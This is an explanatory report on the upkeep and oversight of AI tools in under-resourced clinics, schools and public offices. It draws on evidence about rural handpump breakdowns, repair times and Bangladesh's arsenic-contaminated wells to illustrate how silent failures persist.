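# Deploying AI into institutions that cannot maintain or oversee it

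## What it takes to keep an AI system working, and who cannot do it

An organisation that starts using an AI system has to check that its answers are good enough in the new setting, and to keep checking for as long as the system is in use, because patients, equipment, record-keeping and sometimes the software itself change after installation. Some large hospitals have built committees and data teams for this. Many of the clinics, schools and public offices that now receive AI have nobody who could do it. There is little direct evidence on whether systems in such places get worse without anyone noticing, or on what an institution would need to prevent that.

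A hypothetical rural clinic has one nurse, no data staff and an AI tool that reads chest X-rays or the nurse's notes and suggests a diagnosis. Such settings exist in Rwanda, where 54% of the 1,300 health posts have a working computer and 36% have internet access, according to Ministry of Health figures in the Global Fund's *Thematic Snapshot Rwanda* (2026). The company eFiche, which supplies electronic records to some of these posts, plans an assistant that would suggest diagnoses and treatments to their nurses, according to Grand Challenges' *AI-Enhanced Clinical Decision Support for Nurse-Led Health Posts in Rwanda*. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000*, a $50 million pilot with the Gates Foundation for African health care, also begins in Rwanda.

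The nurse will notice some failures at once, such as when the power or the internet goes out and the tool stops. The Global Fund reports that before the Society for Family Health Rwanda set up a support system, trouble with electricity, internet or equipment could halt work for days at a time at the posts the society builds and equips. A visible failure is one that stops a system or that its users notice at once. In a silent failure, the system keeps producing output that is no longer good enough, and nobody has noticed.

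*AI Monitoring*, from the US-based Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), describes a model that predicted which heart-failure patients would soon return to hospital. Most of its high-risk flags were wrong, but this could easily have gone unnoticed because the model passed the usual statistical test, which measures how well a model ranks patients from lower to higher risk. The oversight committee found the problem by asking how often the flags were right, which it could do because it had data scientists to answer the question.

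### The five tasks of upkeep

Before an institution uses an AI tool on patients, it has to measure how well the tool performs in the place that will use it. This requires confirmed outcomes, meaning the true answer for each case, established independently of the AI. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria, shows why the independence matters. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a large language model, a program that reads and generates text. They liked the advice and changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients. The investigators also ran laboratory tests for common conditions and had physicians on site examine and treat the same patients and judge the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced. The physicians saw little or no improvement, so a clinic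 that relied on its staff's satisfaction would have reached a different conclusion.

In a large hospital, data scientists make this first measurement on the hospital's own records, or they run the tool in "silent mode", where it produces answers on live cases that clinicians do not see. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of 18 studies by El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), includes one by Kwong and colleagues (2022), who found that their model did markedly worse in its first silent trial than in earlier tests. The nurse's clinic has no radiologist to supply a second reading and no one to compare the two, so it would have to trust the supplier's figures. Those figures usually come from elsewhere. A researcher told KFF Health News' *Rural Health Payout* that developers mostly test medical AI at large academic hospitals and train it on urban patients.

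Someone has to monitor an AI system after installation, mainly because of drift, a change in patients, data, equipment or practice that makes a fixed AI model less accurate than it was when tested. A laboratory's switch to a different assay can cause drift, and Subasri and colleagues (2025), whose study is also in the review by El Arab and colleagues, counted such switches among the harmful shifts they detected. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford Health Care's monitoring framework, which covers whether the software is running, whether its output stays accurate and whether it still benefits patients and clinicians. Each system has a plan that specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act and what they must do. Under the hospital procedure in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), senior clinicians and safety teams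 meet weekly or monthly to review signals such as alert rates, clusters of cases where doctors overrode the system, and the number of IT complaints.

None of this has an obvious counterpart in the clinic. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that when AI reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, radiologists re-read a random sample. Staff report so few incidents with medical devices that incident reports alone would probably miss a decline in the AI's performance. The nurse cannot re-read the sample. A patient whose tuberculosis the tool missed may return months later or go to another facility, and either way the nurse sees only one sick person, which is not enough to reveal a pattern of missed cases.

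If the nurse does suspect a problem, the next task is to find the cause. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists drift, mismatched data, a confusing interface, limits in the training data, overworked staff and poor staff training as possible causes. A wrong guess can do harm. For example, a model may correctly warn that a patient will deteriorate. If staff step in and the patient stays well, the records show a warning with no deterioration after it, which makes the model look wrong. Kim and colleagues (2025), reported in the review by El Arab and colleagues, showed that this loop can make a successful model appear to decline, and that monitoring which allows for it can avoid harmful retraining. *High Time for Pathology AI* accordingly treats retraining as an option to consider after an investigation, never as an automatic response.

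According to IHI, some organisations make three people jointly responsible for each model: a clinical lead who knows the care, a data scientist who can interpret the model's performance and an IT professional who runs the infrastructure. Diagnosing a fault draws on all three kinds of knowledge. The nurse in the clinic knows the care and can report a suspected fault.

Correction comes fourth. Depending on the cause, it may mean recalibrating the model, changing which images reach it, retraining staff or replacing the product. A hospital also needs a record of versions, someone to approve each update and a way to restore the previous version if an update makes things worse. Money and staff are only part of the difficulty for a small institution. AHA's *Closing the Digital Divide* (2026), a discussion among rural health leaders that the American Hospital Association published and Microsoft sponsored,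 notes that rural hospitals often lack the patient volume to adapt a model to local conditions.

The clinic's realistic option is to call the supplier. Rwanda's family-health posts have a 24-hour help desk that handles power cuts, the records system, broken equipment and questions about diagnosis. But a help desk like this only responds to calls, and staff have no reason to call when a system fails without any visible sign.

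Last, the institution must be able to switch the system off and continue without it. That takes a threshold agreed beforehand, a person with the authority to act on it, and a fallback way of working. A large hospital that suspends its X-ray tool sends the films back to its radiologists. The clinic may have received the tool because it had no radiologist, so its fallback is the nurse's judgement, a referral to a distant hospital, or no reading at all. The nurse therefore has a good reason to keep using a tool that looks doubtful. Even a hospital can lack the authority to act. Grande Ronde Hospital in Oregon receives its electronic records from a larger institution, and its medical staff president, Aaron Grigg, said in the AHA discussion that tools sometimes arrive without any process for local input.

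An institution's oversight capacity is the staff, data, money and authority it has to notice, diagnose, correct or stop a faulty system. These tasks depend on one another, so a gap in an early one weakens those that follow. An institution that didn't measure a system's accuracy at the start cannot tell from a later figure whether accuracy has declined. If it has no fallback, it may keep using the system even after staff raise a well-founded alarm.

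### What kind of system it is

A fixed predictive model, such as most AI X-ray readers, learns once from past cases, and then the developer freezes it. It will give the same image the same score today and in five years, so if its performance gets worse, the cause is a change in the world around it or in the data it receives.

A hosted language model runs on the supplier's computers, and the clinic reaches it over the internet. The supplier can change the model, the hidden instructions that steer it or the filters around it, and can also retire the model. A clinic that tested its note-reading tool in March may be using a different one under the same name in June. Some contracts keep a version unchanged for a while, but someone at the clinic has to know to ask for this. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* leaves responsibility with the institution rather than the supplier.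 The institution should keep its own record of the version in use and reassess the system when the version changes.

An institution can also keep a copy of a model on its own machine. The copy works when the internet is down, and *Deploying medical AI in low-resource settings* (Al-Ganad, Al-Shahdhi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 44 studies, includes offline-capable models among the remedies for poor connectivity. Nobody outside can change the copy without the institution's consent, but nobody outside will repair it either unless someone arranges for that. The institution also has to maintain the computer and handle backups and security. A local copy can drift like any other fixed model. The categories overlap in practice, since a supplier can also host a fixed X-ray model and replace it with a newer one.

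Tools that write text are also harder to check. An X-ray score can be checked against a confirmed outcome, but a paragraph of advice can be accurate and still be incomplete or unsafe for the patient. IHI reports that the standard measures do not work well for these tools and that good practice is still being developed. The language model studies in the review by El Arab and colleagues were safety tests done before deployment, and gave no evidence on whether monitoring works in routine use.

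### Weak capacity in rich and well-funded places

Al-Ganad and colleagues found a clear shortage of people able to manage and validate AI tools in low- and middle-income countries, alongside unreliable electricity and fragmented records. The United States shares at least the shortage of people. In *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) write that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. The guidance they discuss, from the Joint Commission (the main US hospital accreditor) and the Coalition for Health AI, asks hospitals to validate models on local data and monitor them continuously. They argue that a small community hospital is more likely to buy a finished product and trust the vendor's assurances, and that for many hospitals the guidance "may be aspirational".

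Executives of such hospitals give similar accounts. Amy McDaniel, who runs Iowa Specialty Hospital, said in the AHA discussion that its cybersecurity team largely handles AI oversight and that the hospital is "essentially at square one" on policy. At Winona Health in Minnesota, AI falls under general IT governance. Staff who watch a network for outages and intrusions have no particular reason to notice that a model has begun to miss pneumonia.

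Central Montana Medical Center, which has 25 beds and serves about 7,000 people, turned to AI while facing limited staff and growing administrative work, according to a case study from the AHA (2026). Its position is common, and the staff shortage that makes AI attractive also leaves institutions without the people who would check it. Public funding now also encourages AI adoption. Most US states have included AI in their plans under a federal rural health programme, according to *Evolving tools* (2026), from the National Rural Health Association (NRHA). The association has also told the federal health department that rural facilities often lack the expertise to evaluate vendors' claims, and it wants validation on rural patients made mandatory (NRHA, 2026).

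An institution's size does not determine whether it can maintain an AI system. Schneck Medical Center, a smaller institution in Seymour, Indiana, has an executive AI committee and requires every tool to pass a fresh validation each year. Large institutions also have gaps. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) reports that most radiology AI in use lacks robust performance monitoring. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which only 58.1% of US hospitals did any monitoring after installation in 2024.

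Evidence of this kind is much harder to find for school districts and local benefit offices in rich countries, and the case for including them rests mainly on the resemblance. A small district that buys software to flag pupils at risk of dropping out may wait years to learn which pupils do. A benefit office learns that it wrongly refused a claim mainly when the claimant appeals, and many never do. Some evidence comes from Latin America. Derechos Digitales' *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports that governments there struggle with fragmented databases and incompatible computer systems, and that the people whose data is involved include jobseekers, applicants for state assistance and pupils in public schools.

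A large budget does not guarantee capacity either. In *Managing the AI Future*, a commentary on Iraq and its Kurdistan Region, Aqrawi-Whitcomb (2026) writes that "fragility is not poverty." The region's digital payroll serves more than 800,000 people, and the region suffered 809 drone and missile attacks between February and April 2026. Aqrawi-Whitcomb considers what could happen if AI were added to that payroll. Officials might have the money and legal authority to oversee it but still lose the connections and records they need to do so for days or weeks. The commentary recommends writing the last of the five tasks into the contract before purchase, so that the contract states who may pause or reverse a decision and how the service continues when data or connectivity fail. This argument is based on one region's circumstances and has not yet been tested, but it does show that an institution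 can lose capacity it once had.

### Why water pumps are the comparison

AI research has the least to offer on the weakest institutions. El Arab and colleagues narrowed 1,214 database records to 18 studies, most of them from high-income countries. Rural water supply has a far longer record. For decades, governments and aid agencies have drilled wells, fitted handpumps and handed them to village committees, which then had to find the spare parts, the mechanic and the money. Surveyors have returned year after year, in many countries, to check which pumps still worked, and many did not. Much like the nurse, the committees had to maintain technology that an outsider had chosen and paid to install, and they had little say in either decision.

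The comparison has limits, and they pull in different directions. A dry pump is a visible failure: the whole village knows by evening. Pump surveys are therefore evidence about repair, money and handover when detection costs nothing, and they offer little guidance on how long a hidden fault lasts. If known faults go unrepaired, hidden ones will hardly fare better. On the other hand, software does not wear out as a pump's seals do, and a supplier can correct thousands of copies in an afternoon where each broken pump needs a mechanic on site. AI could prove easier to maintain than pumps, provided the supplier is still there and knows that something is wrong. (The same supplier can also send one bad update to every clinic at once.)

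No comparable count of working and failing AI systems has come to light. The closest is *Report of AI Repositories v. 2.0* (Gutiérrez, Castellanos-Sánchez and colleagues, 2025), an inventory of automated systems in Colombia's public sector. It lists 400 systems, 63% of them AI and the rest simpler automation. It classes 355 as active, meaning that a public body is running or piloting them, whatever the quality of their output. The researchers found public information on results for only 23% of the systems, so the inventory cannot show how many work.

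## How often rural water pumps break, and why they stay broken

Surveyors have counted how many handpumps are out of order, but no comparable count exists for AI systems. Almost 200 million people in sub-Saharan Africa, 18.5% of the population, get their main drinking water from about 700,000 handpumps, according to Ask for Water's *Stop the Rot III* (2022). Roughly a quarter of the pumps are out of order on any given day. Poor equipment accounts for some of this, but much depends on how long villages wait for repairs. A pump that breaks once a year and is repaired within three days hardly affects the count.

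### How many pumps are out of order

For about ten years, the figure usually given for the share of rural water pumps not working was 36%. It comes from a 2007 table that appears in Harvey and Narkevic's *Sustainable Rural Water Supplies (SRWS) Flagship* (2009), a work plan for the Rural Water Supply Network (RWSN), an international network of water professionals. Of the 355,071 pumps in the table, across 21 countries, 128,209 were not working. RWSN's *Handpump Data 2009* covers the same countries except Tanzania, and the percentage is the same.

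Most of the entries are expert estimates. The table cites only a named informant for many countries and a source such as a UNICEF country profile for others. Where nobody had an inventory, the compilers estimated the number of pumps by dividing the number of people using handpumps by 250. Nigeria's entry is a round 80,000 pumps with exactly half of them broken, and it accounts for nearly a third of all the broken pumps in the table. Without Nigeria, the share of pumps that are broken falls to 32%. Liberia's row lists 930 of 1,350 pumps as out of order but mistakenly gives the failure rate as 31%, which is the share that worked. Harvey and Narkevic acknowledged that research on the subject was sparse and that the available information was usually a "snapshot".

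Foster, Furey and colleagues (2019), in *Functionality of handpump water supplies*, replaced these estimates with inventories and reports that anyone can look up. They found usable data for 38 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. They used a count of the whole country where they could, and otherwise a nationally representative sample or a full count of some regions or districts. They put an estimate in Category A if they could find out how the data had been collected, and in Category B if they could not. In the median country, 27–28% of pumps were out of order, whether they used all the estimates, only Category A, or only the nationally representative estimates in Category A. Individual countries ranged from 11% in Burkina Faso, with 52,596 pumps, to 58% in Burundi, where the inventory held only 229.

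Foster and colleagues estimated that the region had 680,000 pumps in 2015, of which about 175,000, or 26%, did not work. They estimated figures for countries with missing data and adjusted old surveys to a common year. If each country's share of broken pumps had risen or fallen by one percentage point a year since its survey, the regional figure would be between 22% and 29%. They put the capital tied up in the broken pumps at $1.5–2.5 billion.

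The countries and the method both changed between the 36% and 26% figures, so the drop is not evidence of progress. A 2018 paper on rural water supplies by Bonsor, MacDonald and colleagues, *The need for a standard approach to assessing the functionality*, reports that estimates of the share not working range from 15% to 50% and have stayed in that range since the 1970s, through several changes in how agencies introduce and manage pumps.

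The 26% figure is probably too low. Surveyors miss abandoned pumps that villagers have dismantled or forgotten. Foster and colleagues also had to accept each source's definition of a working pump, and one of their main databases counts a pump as working if it gives any water on the day of the visit. More pumps would fail stricter tests of yield and water quality. Official records can understate the problem even more. In the Indian state of Bihar, a 2012 assessment found 19.5% of handpumps out of order, while the national ministry's information system later showed 1.9%. The years differ, but Foster and colleagues found similar gaps elsewhere in India and concluded that the ministry's system understates the problem. A register of AI systems that relied on public bodies' reports about their own tools could understate failures in the same way.

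### Failure in the first years

*What's Working, Where, and for How Long* (Banks and Furey, RWSN, 2016) uses a public database of water point surveys in Africa and Asia, which covers taps and other kinds of water point as well as handpumps. Almost 15% of water points had stopped working one year after installation, and 25% by the fourth year. Among points two years old, the failure rate was 10% in Sierra Leone and 27% in Tanzania.

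The steepest loss of working pumps comes in the first year. If wear were the main cause, failures would be rare at first and increase with age. Banks and Furey suspect poor installation: boreholes in the wrong place, bad construction, unchecked hardware, and no one returning to fix problems.

A study from the Aquaya Institute, a research organisation, found fewer early failures. It used monitoring data on 1,805 randomly selected water points from ten charity-run programmes in nine countries in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. Murray reports in *Rural Water Point Functionality* that 92% of the points built within the previous year worked, compared with 79% of older ones, whose average age was 3.5 years. So 8% of the new points had failed, while Banks and Furey found almost 15%. The choice of programmes may explain part of the difference, since charities that monitor their water points may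 also build them more carefully. Among the older points, the odds that a tap on a piped system worked were 74% lower than for a borehole with a handpump.

Both studies compare newer water points with older ones rather than following the same pumps as they aged. The older water points may have been built less well, which would exaggerate the effect of age, or the worst of them may have disappeared from the records, which would hide some of it.

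Even a well-run programme will have some pumps out of order. In *Beyond ‘functionality’ of handpump-supplied rural water services in developing countries*, Carter and Ross (2016) built a simple model of a pump population of mixed ages and concluded that the share working would not normally exceed about 85%. In their model, improving service means reducing early abandonment and total downtime.

### What slow repair does to the count

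The link between downtime and the survey figures is a short formula. It goes back to a United Nations and World Bank project that monitored some 2,700 handpumps in 17 countries in the 1980s. Arlosoroff, Tschannerl and colleagues (1987), in *Community Water Supply*, decided that the usual engineering measure, the average time before a machine fails, was the wrong one for villages, because so many pumps stood idle while waiting for a mechanic. They measured instead the share of all time in which a pump works. Turned round to give the share of time lost, it reads:

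share of time out of service = repair time / (time between failures + repair time)

Repair time here means the time from a breakdown until water flows again, and the time between failures runs from one repair to the next breakdown. Arlosoroff and colleagues compared a sturdy pump with a weaker one. The sturdy pump runs for 18 months and then stays broken for two months until a mobile team fixes it, so it works 90% of the time. The weaker pump runs for only eight months, but a local mechanic gets it working again in a week, so it works 97% of the time.

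When many pumps break down at different times, the share a surveyor will find broken on a given day equals the share of time each pump is out of service. The table below applies the formula to hypothetical repair times.

| Repair time | Pump runs 6 months between failures | Pump runs 1 year between failures | Pump runs 2 years between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.6% out of service | 0.8% | 0.4% |
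| 30 days | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| 120 days | 40% | 25% | 14% |

If pumps run for a year between failures, three-day repairs keep less than 1% of them out of service at any time, while 120-day repairs keep a quarter out of service. Slow repair alone can therefore put one in four pumps out of service, the share Foster and colleagues found, even when the pumps are fairly reliable.

Only the ratio of the time between failures to the repair time matters, so doubling the first helps exactly as much as halving the second. But repair time has more room for improvement. Cutting a repair from 120 days to three is a fortyfold gain, and some villages manage repairs that fast. To get the same gain from reliability, a pump that fails once a year would have to run for 40 years without a fault, which no handpump will do.

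A real case from northern Ghana comes close to the best row of the table. Osafo-Yeboah (1994), in *Using the Afridev handpump Norrip's experience*, analysed two years of records for 53 pumps. The pumps ran for about ten months between failures, and 109 of their 135 faults were broken rods. Village mechanics could fix most of the broken rods themselves, and the average repair took five days, so the pumps worked 98% of the time. This figure is somewhat flattering because the project gave out free replacement rods while it dealt with a faulty design, and because it didn't count any time a pump was broken before someone reported it.

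The formula assumes that someone eventually repairs every pump, but villages may give up on some of them. If a fifth of all pumps were abandoned and the rest failed once a year and took 30 days to repair, a surveyor would again find 26% out of order. The surveyor could not tell the two situations apart from one visit, yet they call for different remedies, since faster repairs don't help if nobody intends to fix the pump.

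Repeat visits can help separate them. *Longitudinal borehole functionality in 15 rural Ghanaian towns* covers three annual rounds of visits, in which between 81% and 87% of boreholes worked. Of the 51 boreholes visited in all three years, 34 worked every time, three were broken every time, and 14 changed state at least once. In Haiti, according to *Water-Related Infrastructure in a Region of Post-Earthquake Haiti*, about 16% of water points were out of order at the first inventory in 2012 and at each later one, but not always the same ones. In these two places, at least, most broken water points were later repaired. Neither study is a sample of Africa, and neither would include pumps that had vanished before the first visit.

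Villagers know within hours that a pump is dry, so nearly all of its downtime is spent waiting for repair. An AI system can fail silently, so its downtime also has to include the time before anyone notices the fault. If an AI tool develops one fault a year that goes unnoticed for 117 days and then takes three days to correct, it has given bad output for 120 days and falls in the worst row of the table. These numbers, too, are only illustrative.

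### Why villages wait

One simple reason pumps stay broken is that there is no money when they need repair. Reade's *In the quest for sustainability, who might we be marginalising?* (2019), a presentation for the aid organisation GOAL, reports that 62% of water committees had no funds and that collecting money for a repair could take months. Users saw no reason to pay while the pump still worked, and savings had often disappeared by the time a committee needed them. Osafo-Yeboah found the same reluctance in Ghana, where only 62 of the 104 communities in one district had set up the maintenance fund that the project required. Those communities still kept most of their pumps going by collecting money after the water stopped. A clinic that paid for an AI tool's upkeep only after it stopped working would never pay to correct a silent failure, because the tool would still seem to work.

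Arlosoroff and colleagues found in the 1980s that mechanics, tools or spare parts were often unavailable, and that governments lacked the money to send repair teams over long distances. Ownership also seems to matter. Foster and colleagues reviewed Cambodian data in which 20% of communal handpumps were out of order, compared with 5% of private ones. A household that owns a pump can decide to repair it without a meeting, though private pumps may also have fewer users and so less wear.

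Collecting data on broken pumps does not ensure that they get repaired. IRC (2018), a Dutch water and sanitation organisation, describes two districts in Ghana where surveyors collected data on handpumps from 2012 to 2016. During that time, the share out of order stayed at about 20% in Sunyani West and rose from around 30% to 45% in East Gonja. IRC says this happened because nobody had set up the arrangements for using the data, such as budgets, transport and a clear duty to act. It argues that "there's nothing wrong with a pump breaking down" as long as the pump is then repaired.

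In *Connecting narratives and numbers to investigate the interaction*, MacAllister, Whaley and colleagues (2026) examined social and physical causes of pump failure, asking separately why pumps break and why they stay broken. They studied 145 handpump boreholes in Ethiopia, Malawi and Uganda. At each site, a technical team took the pump apart, checked its parts for corrosion, lowered a camera into the borehole and, where possible, pumped the borehole for two hours to see how well the rock supplied water. Over two days, social scientists walked through the village and met with local leaders, the water committee and users. They then scored the community from zero to one on each of seven factors: demand for the pump's water, motivation to repair it, leadership, finances, spare parts, local skills and outside support. The researchers relied on people's memories for breakdowns and downtime in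 the past year.

The sample was purposive. An earlier phase of the project had surveyed a stratified random sample of 600 pumps, and the team chose up to 50 of these in each country to cover all six grades of performance, from good to failed. The study can therefore be used to compare good pumps with bad ones, but its percentages can't be generalized to the three countries. Within the sample, about 58% of pumps had broken down at most once in the previous year, but about half had been out of action for more than four weeks in total. (Some answers were missing, so the two figures cover somewhat different sets of sites.) This pattern of rare breakdowns and long waits matches the bottom row of the table.

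The team then used logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together relate to the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. Whether a pump had failed in the past year was associated mainly with physical and technical factors: the condition of the pump, the depth of the water, how easily water moved through the rock, and how the borehole was built. Whether the year's downtime exceeded four weeks was associated mainly with social factors: demand, finances and access to spare parts. Engineering therefore had most to do with the formula's time between failures, and the institution with its repair time. The division is not perfect, because high and low demand were both associated with more failures, and the most recent breakdown tended to last longer where the rock yielded water slowly, as well as where the village lacked skills and leadership.

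If AI systems are like pumps in this respect, buying a better model would make faults less frequent but do little to shorten them. This is an inference from the comparison and needs to be tested on AI systems.

In Malawi, half of the pumps that needed a repair got one within a month, compared with a little over a third in Ethiopia and Uganda, even though Malawi's communities had the weakest social scores of the three countries. MacAllister and colleagues point to a pump that villagers can repair more easily and to trained mechanics who each serve an area. Suitable equipment and outside help can apparently make up for some of the capacity a village lacks.

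### When a weak system did worse than none

In a result that bears directly on oversight, the study found that communities with a good system for collecting and managing money had the lowest odds of repeated breakdowns, but those with a poor system had higher odds than those with no formal system. The pattern for outside support was similar but weaker, with the highest breakdown rates where support existed but worked poorly.

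Some of the site histories suggest how this could happen. At one Ethiopian site, a foreign charity had maintained the pump with proper lifting equipment, then left abruptly. The district water office took over without that equipment, so its staff had to pull up the iron pipes by hand and were reluctant to attempt some repairs. The pump broke down more than three times in a year, and villagers began to suspect the office of bad faith. They could still call the office, though, which may have discouraged other solutions.

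At a Ugandan site some 400 households relied on a pump under the personal control of one well-connected caretaker. Users had to pay for six or twelve months in advance. When the pump broke, the caretaker already had the money and little reason to hurry, and could even ask for more before arranging a repair. At another Ugandan site, the committee lent out its water fees at interest, and this gave it a motive to collect them in full and on time. Its one breakdown of the year was over within three days. Both places had a fee system, so a survey that only asked whether one existed would have put them in the same category. (The lending scheme had its own cost: harsher fines, and a risk of excluding poorer users.)

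A correlation like this can show that having a system on paper is a poor guide to performance, but not that setting up a weak system causes breakdowns, because the same pattern could arise in other ways. Frequent breakdowns may come first, draining a village's fund and wearing out its mechanic's patience. MacAllister and colleagues suspect a similar explanation for another odd result, in which stronger leadership went with more failures. Leaders may emerge because the pump keeps breaking. They also suggest that villagers with no outside support may report fewer problems, or fix small ones themselves.

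The result may also partly reflect the counting method, because a pump that is already broken cannot break again. A pump that always runs for 120 days after a repair will fail about three times a year if the village gets it mended in three days. If the village has no help and waits 245 days, the pump will fail only once a year, which looks better on a count of breakdowns, but the village will have no water from it for two-thirds of the time. The downtime results are consistent with this explanation, since the year's downtime increased as finances got worse, and villages that had no system showed no advantage.

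The samples were also small, with 100 sites in the breakdown analysis and 70 in the analysis of yearly downtime. An automatic procedure chose among eleven candidate factors. The researchers call the work exploratory and say its statistical findings apply only to the sites they studied.

The study gives a clinic with an AI tool reason to check whether its help desk or oversight committee has the equipment, money and authority to get faults corrected. It is not a reason to do without one, because in these villages the maintenance systems that worked well were associated with the fewest breakdowns.

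## Equipment that runs but no longer does its job

The share of pumps that count as working falls steeply when surveyors go beyond asking whether a pump gives water and also ask how much it gives, how long it was out of action in the past year, and whether the water is fit to drink. Villagers can judge the flow and the downtime themselves, but they cannot tell whether the water is fit to drink by looking at it. Much of what an AI tool produces is similarly hard to judge by inspection.

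### Four meanings of a working pump

In 2016, the British Geological Survey's Hidden Crisis project compared different definitions of a working pump by surveying 200 handpump boreholes each in Ethiopia, Malawi and Uganda. The same project later took apart the 145 pumps described above. *UPGro Hidden Crisis Research Consortium. Survey 1 Country Report, Uganda* (Owor, MacDonald and colleagues, 2017) describes the stratified random sample used there. The team sorted districts by geology and poverty, drew ten at random from the 25 that were practical to survey, and then drew 20 villages in each. Residents of each village listed every handpump borehole they had access to, and the team picked one at random. The designs in the other two countries were similar. Owor and colleagues acknowledge that treating the results as national assumes that the 25 districts resemble Uganda's other 87.

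Each pump faced four tests, each adding a requirement to the one before. First, the pump had to give some water during the visit. Second, it had to deliver at least 10 litres a minute, the yield it was designed for, after 30 minutes of steady pumping. Third, its users had to report fewer than 30 days of downtime in the past year. Fourth, its water had to meet World Health Organization (WHO) standards for chemicals and contain no thermotolerant coliforms, bacteria that indicate faecal contamination.

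The Ethiopian results come from *OR/17/024 Executive summary* (Kebede, MacDonald and colleagues, 2017) and cover only the country's volcanic highlands. The Malawian results come from *Survey 1 Country Report* (Mwathunga, MacDonald and colleagues, 2017).

| Share of all pumps that pass | Ethiopia | Malawi | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives water on the day | 82% | 74% | 55% |
| ... and yields enough | 59% | 67% | 34% |
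| ... and was down for less than 30 days | 45% | 58% | 23% |
| ... and has safe water | 28% | 41% | 18% |

Ethiopia has the best pumps by the first test, but Malawi overtakes it as soon as yield counts. Among pumps that gave water, about two-thirds in Ethiopia and Uganda and 45% in Malawi failed at least one of the later tests. (The Malawi summary also states that 42% of working pumps lack sufficient yield or reliability. Its own figures give 22%; the 42% is a share of all pumps, including the dry ones.)

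Villagers know when a pump is slow because they queue at it, but the ministry doesn't see the low yield. Some official figures omit even dry pumps. Uganda's national figure for working rural water supplies was 86%, while the survey's figure for handpump boreholes was 55%. Owor and colleagues think the gap comes from sampling, because their survey drew from all the boreholes in a village. About 31% of the pumps they surveyed had given no water for over a year. IRC (2017) describes earlier interviews at 264 Ugandan water facilities, which also found that relatively many systems worked but only 34% met national norms for quality, quantity, reliability and access.

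Villagers cannot see contamination either. *Drinking water quality from rural handpump-boreholes in Africa* (Lapworth, MacDonald and colleagues, 2020) analysed dry-season samples from 428 pumps in the three countries. It found coliforms at 21% of sites and chemicals above WHO health limits at 9%, mainly manganese, fluoride and nitrate. A single colony in 100 millilitres is enough to fail the bacterial standard, so some of the pumps that failed would pose little risk. However, the survey left out Ethiopia's Rift Valley, which is known for high fluoride.

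A well-run village committee does not solve this problem. The researchers scored local management on finance, maintenance, decision-making and outside support, and judged it functional or better at 85% of the Ethiopian sites and 86% of the Malawian ones. Mwathunga and colleagues found no simple relationship between those scores and the condition of the pumps. A committee can collect fees and call a mechanic promptly but still have no way to test for bacteria.

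Some faults were also hidden underground. MacAllister, Nedaw and colleagues (2022) dismantled their 145 pumps for *Contribution of physical factors to handpump borehole functionality in Africa* and found corrosion in 53% of the galvanised pipes and damage in 82% of the plastic ones. The sample was purposive, so these are not national rates. They also found that 19% of the boreholes were in rock that could not supply water fast enough to sustain a handpump. Better maintenance would not have helped these boreholes, because they had been poor from the start.

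### Arsenic in the wells of Bangladesh

In Bangladesh, millions of wells pumped water reliably, but for years that water was contaminated with arsenic. *Contamination of drinking-water by arsenic in Bangladesh* (Smith, Lingas and Rahman, 2000) recounts the history. People had long drunk from ponds and other surface water, and the microbes in it caused much illness and death, especially among small children. During the 1970s, UNICEF and the government's Department of Public Health Engineering installed tube-wells to provide safer water. A tube-well is a narrow pipe that reaches groundwater, usually less than 200 metres down, with a hand pump on top. In the 1980s, private suppliers took over and installed millions more.

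Nobody tested the water for arsenic, which occurs naturally in the country's groundwater, because at the time nobody regarded it as a problem in water supplies and the standard tests did not include it. The pumps ran well and the water was clear. Arsenic has no taste or smell, as Columbia University notes, so households could not tell a contaminated well from a clean one, and they had good reason to prefer either to a pond.

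The first warning came from India, where in 1983 K. C. Saha, a dermatologist in Calcutta, identified patients from West Bengal with skin lesions caused by arsenic. They had discoloured patches on the chest and limbs, and hard growths on the palms and soles. By 1987 the patients included several from neighbouring Bangladesh. Investigators ruled out other causes, tested the patients' water and traced the arsenic to tube-wells. But no test inside Bangladesh found arsenic until 1993, when the public health engineering department sampled a few wells in Nawabganj district, according to the encyclopedia Banglapedia. The problem became more widely known after a seminar in Calcutta in February 1995.

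A well first used in 1975 would have been in service for 18 years by then. The disease accounts for much of the wait. Smith and colleagues report that skin lesions usually appear about ten years after first exposure, and skin cancer after more than twenty. But six years also passed between the first known patients from Bangladesh and the first test there, and the official measure of progress did not show the problem. In 1997, four years after that test, UNICEF reported that it had passed its goal for 2000 of bringing "safe" water to 80% of the population. The figure counted people with access to tube-wells, ring-wells and taps.

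In 1998 the British Geological Survey took 2,022 samples from wells in 41 districts and found that 35% exceeded Bangladesh's limit of 50 micrograms of arsenic per litre, which is five times the WHO guideline. The share ranged from 3% in Cox's Bazar to 94% in Gopalganj. A larger survey, reported in the British Geological Survey's *Arsenic contamination of groundwater in Bangladesh* (2001), covered almost the whole country. It found arsenic above the national limit in 27% of shallow wells, but in only 1% of wells deeper than 150 metres. The WHO guideline was exceeded in 46% of shallow wells. These results implied about 1.5 to 2.5 million contaminated wells.

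Estimates of the number of people exposed depend on the limit and the method. Smith and colleagues cite about 21 million people above 50 micrograms and roughly twice as many above 10. Their range of 35 to 77 million covers everyone in regions where some wells were contaminated, including many people who drank from clean ones. Hoque and Dewan's *Why is the drive for arsenic-safe drinking water losing momentum?* cites higher early estimates of 35 million and 57 million for the two limits, falling to 22 million and 52 million by 2009. In 2019 about 12% of the population still drank water above the national limit, according to REACH's *Key findings from the Bangladesh MICS 2018-2019* (2021). Davy's *New study estimates that millions continue to be exposed to arsenic contamination* (2026) reports a more recent estimate of over 24 million people exposed to unsafe levels. The methods differ too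 much for these figures to show a precise trend, but millions of people were still drinking contaminated water three decades after the contamination was discovered.

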